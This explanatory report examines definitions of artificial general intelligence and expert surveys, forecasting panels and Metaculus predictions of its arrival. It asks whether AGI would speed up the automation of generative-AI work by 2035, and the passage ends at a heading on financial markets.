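# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and whether it would speed up the automation of generative AI's work by 2035

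## What the claim says and how its terms are defined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said they intend to build it, according to *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Forecasts for its arrival range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

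Generative AI produces text, computer code, images, recordings or analyses in response to a person's request. People already use it at work to write, program, illustrate, analyze data and answer customers. Many expect AGI to take over that work entirely. Stated as a falsifiable claim, the expectation is that if AGI arrives before 2035, AI will by 2035 do more of the work that people now do with generative AI than it would have done without AGI.

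The claim is that more of generative AI's work would be automated by 2035 with AGI than without it. Ordinary improvement in AI could raise automation a good deal by then, so a rise from today's level would not by itself show that AGI had sped it up. The work being measured also has to stay fixed, for example as the hours people spend in 2026 on tasks they do with generative AI. Otherwise, every new use of the technology would change the measure.

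Even if its terms are carefully defined, the claim is hard to test, because AGI will either arrive by 2035 or not, and nobody will observe both outcomes. The claim is about what AGI would cause, so a correlation between early AGI and high automation would not establish it. If AGI arrives early, lesser AI will probably have improved fast too, and that would increase automation by 2035 even if AGI itself added nothing.

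### Four definitions of AGI

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, defines two terms in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both come with an instruction to respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

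The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

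Google DeepMind's researchers replaced a single threshold for AGI with five levels of performance: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. An emerging AGI matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and a superhuman one outperforms all skilled people. They rated the then-current versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging.

| Definition | What AI must be able to do | Whom it must match or beat | Cost limit | Physical work |
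|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Below the human cost | Counts |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Below the human cost | Counts |
| AGI in LEAP | 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the human cost | Does not count |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A wide range of non-physical tasks | From unskilled people up to all skilled people | None | Does not count |

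Researchers date HLMI and FAOL decades apart, at 2042 and 2098 in the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. This is puzzling because the two terms appear to describe the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found the same gap in earlier rounds and could not explain it, though they suggested some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may push people towards later dates. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

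*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose prose was largely drafted by language models, makes that last mistake too. It describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. It also gives HLMI an older and much weaker definition from a different survey, under which machines need only carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. A date for "HLMI" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition its author used.

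LEAP's definition is also imprecise. A footnote to the same publication describes the target as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. The forecasters were also predicting the panel's opinion, since the question was when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. The cost limit matters most for the claim about 2035. Under LEAP's definition, AGI could cost four times as much as the people it outperforms, and most employers would then have little reason to replace anyone. The definition of HLMI excludes that case because it requires the system to be cheaper than the worker.

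METR lists two definitions of AGI based on economic results: $100 billion in profits, and world output growing by 10% a year. Growth on that scale could hardly happen unless AI were already doing a great deal of work, so "AGI brings more automation" would be close to true by definition. The claim is informative only if AGI is defined by what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

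### Two hard cases

The definitions differ on how to classify a system that does most desk work well but cannot learn on the job. Such a system might write a good contract but never learn that a particular client hates arbitration clauses. It is neither HLMI nor FAOL, because some tasks consist of learning. Under LEAP's definition, the answer depends on how learning is counted. If learning is one task among many, the system can fail it and still meet the 90% threshold. If what experienced professionals have learned affects nearly everything they do, the system falls short of the 90th percentile on almost every task. Google DeepMind's scheme would assign the system a level based on its performance instead of a yes or no.

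Sarma and colleagues describe a scheme by Dan Hendrycks and others that divides general intelligence into ten domains taken from cognitive psychology and scores AI on each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57% overall, up from 27% for GPT-4. The scores showed critical weaknesses in current systems, including long-term memory.

The other case is a real product, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber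 skills improve*.

Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra kept its internal reasoning between moves and scored 99.9%, using fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised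 five of its metrics after the launch.

The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same harness. The higher score is arguably more informative for predicting automation, since an employer would buy the model together with whatever memory its maker supplies. Neither score measures how well the model does real work, though, and ARC Prize said the result is not proof of AGI, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

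Astra did well, but far from perfectly, on tests closer to office work. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a multi-step workflow. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. GDPval, OpenAI's test built from tasks in paid occupations, bears directly on this definition, but the company published no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026).

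Astra is not HLMI and is nowhere near FAOL, because both include surgery and electrical wiring. No published result shows it beating strong professionals at 90% of their tasks in every desk occupation. Its 41.4% score on AutomationBench's workflows is some evidence that it does not, although the benchmark is not a sample of whole occupations. Whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition is unsettled because there is no test for it. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus complained that Huang had offered no definition, and said that Astra met one or two of the ten points in his own. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said, like Huang, that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI loosely, as the ability to do a wide range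 of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside the system's training.

Counting Astra as AGI changes the question, because the claim's "if" condition is then already met and a 2035 without AGI can no longer happen. The claim is more useful with a definition of AGI that no system has yet met. LEAP's definition fits best because it covers non-physical work, which is where people use generative AI, though its generous cost limit calls for caution.

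### Four things people mean by automation

The following example uses invented figures to show how much the meanings can differ. A customer-service agent answers 100 enquiries a day for an online shop.

An enquiry is exposed to AI if AI could in principle affect it. Of the 100 enquiries, 80 are exposed, because they arrive as text and the answers are in the shop's records. These include enquiries where AI would only draft a reply for the agent to correct and send, which is assistance rather than automation.

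Perhaps 60 are enquiries that an AI system could settle as well as the agent, with nobody checking. This is technical feasibility, which AI Impacts asks about. Grace and colleagues quite liberally counted a single task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system to do it within a year.

For 40 of them, the AI system would also be cheaper after the shop has paid for computing, connecting the system to its orders and refunds, and fixing mistakes, which makes those 40 profitable automation. If the agent costs $20 an hour, a system that outperforms the agent at $90 an hour can still qualify as AGI under LEAP's definition, but it would not increase the 40.

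The shop has handed over 15, which is actual automation, the only one of the four that the claim concerns. It may not have handed over more because the manager doesn't trust the system with refunds, the contract with the call centre has two years to run, or a regulator insists that customers can reach a person.

A high estimate of exposure to generative AI, meaning how much work it could affect, can't substitute for a forecast of how much work it will automate. For example, Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP but would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The second figure measures a gain in GDP, not a share of tasks, so it can't be subtracted from the first.

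AGI would affect the four differently. Its arrival would, almost by definition, raise technical feasibility for the shop's enquiries to nearly 100. It would raise profitable automation only if it were cheap enough, and no definition in the table above guarantees that the 15 would change. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability existing, its deployment in products and its effect on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

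### Extra automation by 2035 as a sum

The year of arrival decides how long AGI has to make a difference. Let p(t) be the probability that AGI arrives in year t. Let G(s) be the extra automation that AGI has produced s years after its arrival, in percentage points of the work in question, over and above what would have happened anyway. The expected extra automation by 2035 is then

E = Σ p(t) × G(2035 − t), summed over t = 2027, 2028, … 2035.

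An arrival in 2028 leaves seven years, one in 2034 leaves a single year, and one in 2036 contributes nothing.

Calculating the sum requires four inputs. The first is the arrival dates, which give p(t). The other three are part of G. The second is the no-AGI baseline, the automation that would come by 2035 from AI short of AGI. If the baseline is 40%, AGI can add at most 60 percentage points, and if it is 85%, at most 15. The third is the size of the speed-up, or how much faster automation proceeds once AGI is in use, including any help AGI gives to research and economic growth. The fourth is the adoption lag, the time between AI being able to do the work and AI doing much of it.

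Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two medians is only roughly valid, but it gives about 20% by 2039 and less by 2035. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts the chance of a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people by 2035 above 50%.

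For illustration, this example assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year from 2027 to 2035. That chance is 2% a year for the cautious view (18% in total, which if anything overstates that view's estimate) and 6% a year for the early view (54% in total). The example also assumes that the baseline is 40%, and that AGI adds nothing until the adoption lag has passed, then 10 percentage points a year until no work is left to automate. With a three-year lag, AGI arriving in 2027 would add 50 points by 2035, AGI arriving in 2030 would add 20, and AGI arriving in 2032 or later would add none.

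| Adoption lag | Expected extra points, 2% a year | Expected extra points, 6% a year | Average extra points if AGI does arrive by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.4 | 16.2 | 30 |
| 3 years | 3.0 | 9.0 | 16.7 |
| 6 years | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The claim describes the right-hand column, which is above zero in every row, so the claim is true on these assumptions. But with a six-year lag and the cautious dates, AGI adds only 0.6 of a point to the expected figure for 2035, too little for any survey of workplaces to detect. Nearly all of the effect comes from the earliest arrivals. With the six-year lag, only arrivals in 2027 and 2028 contribute, so changing a forecast from "probably by 2035" to "probably by 2033" does not change the result.

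G could also be smaller than a believer in AGI would guess, even if offices adopt it quickly, because progress towards AGI may be gradual. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economic model, defines AGI as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform. It treats work as many small tasks of differing complexity, which technology automates one after another, and AGI is where that process may end. If progress is that smooth, the systems of the year before AGI can do almost everything that AGI can, and they count as part of the baseline. The world in 2035 would then look much the same whether AGI arrived in 2034 or 2036. G would be large only if AGI came early or if something, such as the pace of AI research, changed abruptly once it arrived. G could even be negative if the arrival of AGI alarmed governments into restricting tools that businesses would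 otherwise have kept adopting.

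## What surveys of AI experts say about the arrival of AGI

The sum at the end of the last section requires a probability of AGI for each year up to 2035. The most direct way to estimate these probabilities is to ask people who work on AI, as researchers have done since at least 2009.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers, ran one of the best-known early surveys in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people (attendees of two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field), and 170 replied. The median respondent put a 50% chance on machines doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2040. The latest AI Impacts survey gives almost the same date, 2042, for HLMI, which is much harder to achieve because it covers every task, not just most professions. The later group therefore expected faster progress, even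 though the dates are close.

### How a timeline survey works

AI Impacts chooses its experts by publication record rather than reputation. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and offered them $50 to complete a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. In the invitation, they described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) replied.

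Each respondent saw only some of the questions, chosen at random, and the questions about dates came in two formats. With fixed probabilities, the respondent says in how many years the chance of a milestone will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. With fixed years, the respondent gives the chance that the milestone arrives within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40, because of an old mistake that AI Impacts has kept for consistency.)

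The two formats produce different dates, though they should agree. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. The median respondent given fixed years put only a 30% chance on HLMI within 20 years and did not reach 50% until year 40. When asked when machines could replace a retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

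Questions with fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps people who have to name a year tend to think of one within their own careers, while people asked about the next ten years can give a probability of zero. Every date that AI Impacts publishes combines answers to both types of question.

Three answers per person are not yet a forecast for every year, so AI Impacts fits a curve to them. The curve F<sub>i</sub>(t) is person i's chance that the milestone has arrived by year t. It comes from the gamma family, smooth curves with two adjustable parameters. AI Impacts then averages the N curves at each year:

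F(t) = (1/N) × Σ F<sub>i</sub>(t)

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. In one case Adamczewski shows, the respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He refitted everyone's answers with more flexible curves that match all three points exactly, and the group's dates hardly changed.

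The method of combining the curves matters more. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 1%, 5% and 60%. The mean is 22% and the median is 5%. AI Impacts uses the mean, so a confident minority strongly influences the results for early dates. In 2023 the median answer for HLMI within ten years was 10%, and the mean was 18%. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give unusable results, because some people answer "never", which AI Impacts enters as 100 million years. The 50% point for FAOL would then be about 784,000 years away.

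### Four surveys, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts and its collaborators have asked published researchers nearly identical questions four times. Portfolio (2026) gives the figures for the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey taken | Publication venues sampled | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
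| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analyzed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake. The table leaves out a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues because they reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

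Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years, and those surveyed in 2024 expected it in 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passing of time, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion. The largest part of that change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues between those two surveys, which could have produced a jump by itself. To check, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences and found that their opinions were much like everyone else's. The change was also statistically significant for HLMI and FAOL among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

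The comparison with the survey's concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, is more troubling. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 such tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and the date for FAOL by 48. The difference is partly arithmetic, since a task eight years off can't move 13 years closer. But researchers in 2023 gave later dates than researchers in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, even though they gave an earlier date for HLMI. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because HLMI would include the ability to do those tasks. The distant dates probably depend a good deal on the general mood about AI.

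### Every task or every occupation?

An AI that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the gaps in the last column of the table should be close to zero. AI Impacts gave the two questions to different random groups (1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023), so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. But the answers of random groups that large should not differ by 69 years unless the wording of the questions caused the difference.

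The HLMI question's assumption that science continues undisrupted could explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of the gap only if respondents thought a disruption was very likely and would be very damaging. The earlier questions the FAOL group answered about particular occupations probably matter more. Someone who has just named midwifery, say, as one of the last occupations to be automated will not give an earlier date for full automation than for midwifery. The HLMI group had as much logical reason to think about the hardest task, but nothing prompted them to.

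On this account, FAOL is the more considered answer to the question as literally worded. Some evidence supports the HLMI forecast instead. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If each area kept up that pace, the median one would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But the median area is a lenient test, because automating everything takes as long as automating the slowest area.

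Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same question and pools the answers, giving each group equal weight. He also takes the median of the curves instead of the mean. With the 2023 data, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

He pooled them partly because readers had been citing only one. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave the dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and 13 gave neither. Someone who knows the survey through citations would therefore think researchers expect full automation around 2047.

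The pooled date is a fair correction to that habit, but it is a compromise between two groups, and few people in either group hold it. The FAOL answers are especially polarized. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities from respondents' curves for 2080 and 2100, he found one cluster near zero and another near certainty. His pooled results are widely scattered too. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. If one group understood its question and the other misread it, pooling mixes bad answers in with good ones.

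The FAOL date is less useful than the HLMI date for assessing the claim about generative AI. A researcher might put FAOL at 2100 because they expect surgeons and electricians to be hard to replace, and still expect AI to write contracts and answer customers by 2030. HLMI also includes physical tasks, but its wording is less likely to make respondents think of them.

### A standing panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, avoids some of these problems. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that track how the same people's views change, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample each time. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Panelists also explain their reasoning.

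The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People will quote the 2050, but it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption the chance reaches 50% later. An 80% chance overall means that half of all the probability is used up when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point lies midway between the 50% and 75% dates, or around 2057. (The calculation combines medians from different questions, so it is only approximate.)

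LEAP's experts date AGI later than AI Impacts' respondents date HLMI, which is odd because LEAP's AGI is the easier target. It need not do physical work or be cheaper than a person. The two surveys asked different people. The institute also reports the median expert's forecast, while AI Impacts averages its respondents' curves, and averaging favours early dates. LEAP's panelists also have to allow for the time it takes to convince a majority of their colleagues. It is unclear how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

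In the same wave, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. The shift is real but small, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowering it by that much.

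On average, experts now give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. The panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages run higher than medians here, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but some panelists evidently think AI could matter as much as agriculture without anything the panel would call AGI. If they are right, much of the automation in 2035 would happen even without AGI.

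#### The scenario error

Many people know one of LEAP's earlier results in an incorrect form. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at software engineering and makes major medical advances on its own. The institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to what had happened. The experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute at first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

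*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the mistake of treating a predicted share of experts as a probability. Neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. That expert answers 23% and sees no chance of rapid progress. Another expert sees a 25% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that 80% of the panel would call it rapid, and a 75% chance of a future in which only 4% would. That expert's answer is also 23% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%).

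The institute corrected its report to describe the figures as shares of panelists. Some other coverage still treats them as probabilities. For example, Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* describes experts as putting "23% odds" on rapid progress. The 2026 AGI question also depends on panelists' future views, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80% is a probability.

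The correction doesn't fix the scenarios themselves. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, another forum post, objects that respondents had only three options. The slow scenario was not especially slow, since it included a household robot of a kind that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect until 2032. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to choose a scenario more optimistic than their own view, which probably raised all the results somewhat.

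### The chance of AGI by 2035

No survey reported a figure for 2035 itself, but the published points on each curve limit what it can be.

| Question and method | Published or derived points | Implied chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023, mean of the curves | 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 | About 28% |
| FAOL, 2023, mean of the curves | 10% by 2037 | Under 10% |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, 2023, median of the curves | 20% by 2048 | Under 20% |
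| AGI in LEAP, 2026, median expert | About 20% by 2039 | Under 20% |

The 28% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2035 assumes a straight line between the estimates for the two dates on either side. It is also out of date, because the forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier in the next survey. If the whole curve moved by the same amount, the chance by 2035 is now about 37%, which was the chance by 2040 in the 2023 survey.

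The illustration in the last section used 18% for a cautious view and 54% for an early one. Most of these results are at or below 18%, and even the updated HLMI figure is well below 54%. Taken literally, the definitions imply that the HLMI and FAOL figures are minimums for AI that does only desk work, since a machine that can do everything can do desk work too. But LEAP respondents, who were asked directly about desk work, gave no higher a figure, which is a reason to doubt that respondents take the definitions very literally.

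### Who answers, and how long ago they answered

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the survey's dates are wrong. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is typical or better for a survey this size, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%. The invitation was vague, so people had little chance to opt in or out because of their opinions, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

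Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. People in Asia replied at 84% of the base rate, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier. Highly cited researchers were also underrepresented, but among respondents, citation counts made no significant difference to the predicted date.

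Public criticism of the survey has often focused on its estimates of the risk of human extinction, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace's strongest check shows that the median estimate stays at 5% after removing every respondent who had given even moderate thought to the social effects of such machines. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the survey, but it doesn't test the dates in the same way.

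Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as reassurance that the sample is not full of enthusiasts, but it also means that the most quoted date in the field comes mostly from people who had not studied the question closely. The respondents are experts in building AI, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they may lack skill at forecasting. The large effects of wording also suggest that respondents lacked settled opinions, since asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by decades. Grace replies that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that rough guesses by informed people are better than unstated ones. This is a reasonable defence of running the survey, but it gives little support to any particular year.

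Sarma and colleagues point out that a survey of AI researchers may overrepresent optimists, because people who believe in AI's potential are more likely to become AI researchers. A higher response rate would not fix this. LEAP provides a partial test because it includes other professions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If researchers' optimism were a large source of bias, economists' answers should have differed from computer scientists'.

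According to Portfolio, AI Impacts acknowledges that its survey probably underrepresents staff at the companies building the most advanced models, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws names. Industry researchers were also less likely to take part in 2023, when their share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents.

Surveys that included more staff from the leading AI companies would probably give earlier dates for AGI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, some from the leading companies and some from universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth. Company staff are worth listening to because they have seen unreleased models. But many also own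 shares that gain value when people expect AGI soon, and people who doubt that AGI is near are less likely to join these companies. Twenty-five interviews can't show how much earlier the survey dates would be, or whether they would be more accurate.

The "2026" survey results are also old, since they record what researchers thought in December 2024. That delay makes them less important, because the HLMI date moved 13 years in the fourteen months before October 2023. Portfolio notes the delay but says it does not reduce the results' importance. LEAP's answers are much more recent, although the panel closed in May 2026, before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's impact forecasts had risen only slightly in nine months, even though AI had been exceeding most panelists'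 short-term forecasts on benchmarks.

The October 2026 poll of 103 researchers is more recent still, and its results look much earlier. Besides the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, according to Playtech, for a total of 66% by about 2031. But the poll was small and its definition of AGI was loose. In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of those expecting AGI within five years must also expect the breakthrough by then.

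## Forecasting platforms, individual forecasters and their records

AI Impacts and LEAP collect predicted dates that nobody can check yet, and few of the researchers who respond have a forecasting record to judge them by. Forecasting websites score their users' accuracy. Metaculus lets anyone forecast topics from elections to natural-gas storage, and it has had two questions open since 2020 on when AGI will arrive.

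### Metaculus and its two questions

A Metaculus user answers a question about a date by spreading probability over the years, and can change the answer at any time. The site combines all the answers into a community prediction, giving recent ones more weight, and publishes the median and quartiles. Users earn points for the probability they put near the true date. Sarma and colleagues say the site is strongly calibrated on well-specified, short-term questions, meaning that about 70% of the events it rates 70% likely happen. The AGI questions stay open until about 2200, so a user who expects AGI in 2090 is unlikely to live long enough to receive the points.

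The older question opened in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus later gave it the more modest title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret
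- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses take a vote.

The newer question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has stricter criteria. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a Turing test, have robotic abilities and score highly on both MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Neither question requires the system to be cheaper than a person or to do all the work of any occupation, so a system could satisfy both and still be unable to replace an office worker.

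The earliest medians in the table below come from the AI news site The Decoder, Sarma and colleagues, and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). The rest come from copies of Metaculus's pages.

| Date of the reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| Later in 2020 | – | About 2070 | Sarma and colleagues |
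| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The crowd's expected wait for general AI has risen and fallen. It was about five years in February 2025, more than seven and a half years in October 2025, and four years by October 2026. Both medians moved earlier in the three months that included the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which fits Sarma and colleagues' observation that crowds often update quickly after a major release.

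The Decoder reported that the weak question's median had fallen from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, but the question was still open after January 2026. A median is only a 50% point, so one miss is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. The latest lower quartile is 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the reading, so the crowd was giving about a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. This is possible because the question resolves to the date when a system's abilities became public, even if the judges agree only later.

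For general AI, the latest lower and upper quartiles are March 2028 and October 2036. Linear interpolation between the median and the upper quartile gives a chance of about 70% by the end of 2035, far above the survey results. Part of the difference arises because the platform's target is easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform has to choose criteria that someone can verify, which narrows the target and probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

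Metaculus also asks what share of the American population will have jobs five years after AGI. The median forecast is 39.7%, compared with an actual share of roughly 60% in recent years. That drop would mean a great deal of automation, but only 28 people have answered, and the middle half of their forecasts runs from 17.7% to 55.6%.

### What financial markets imply

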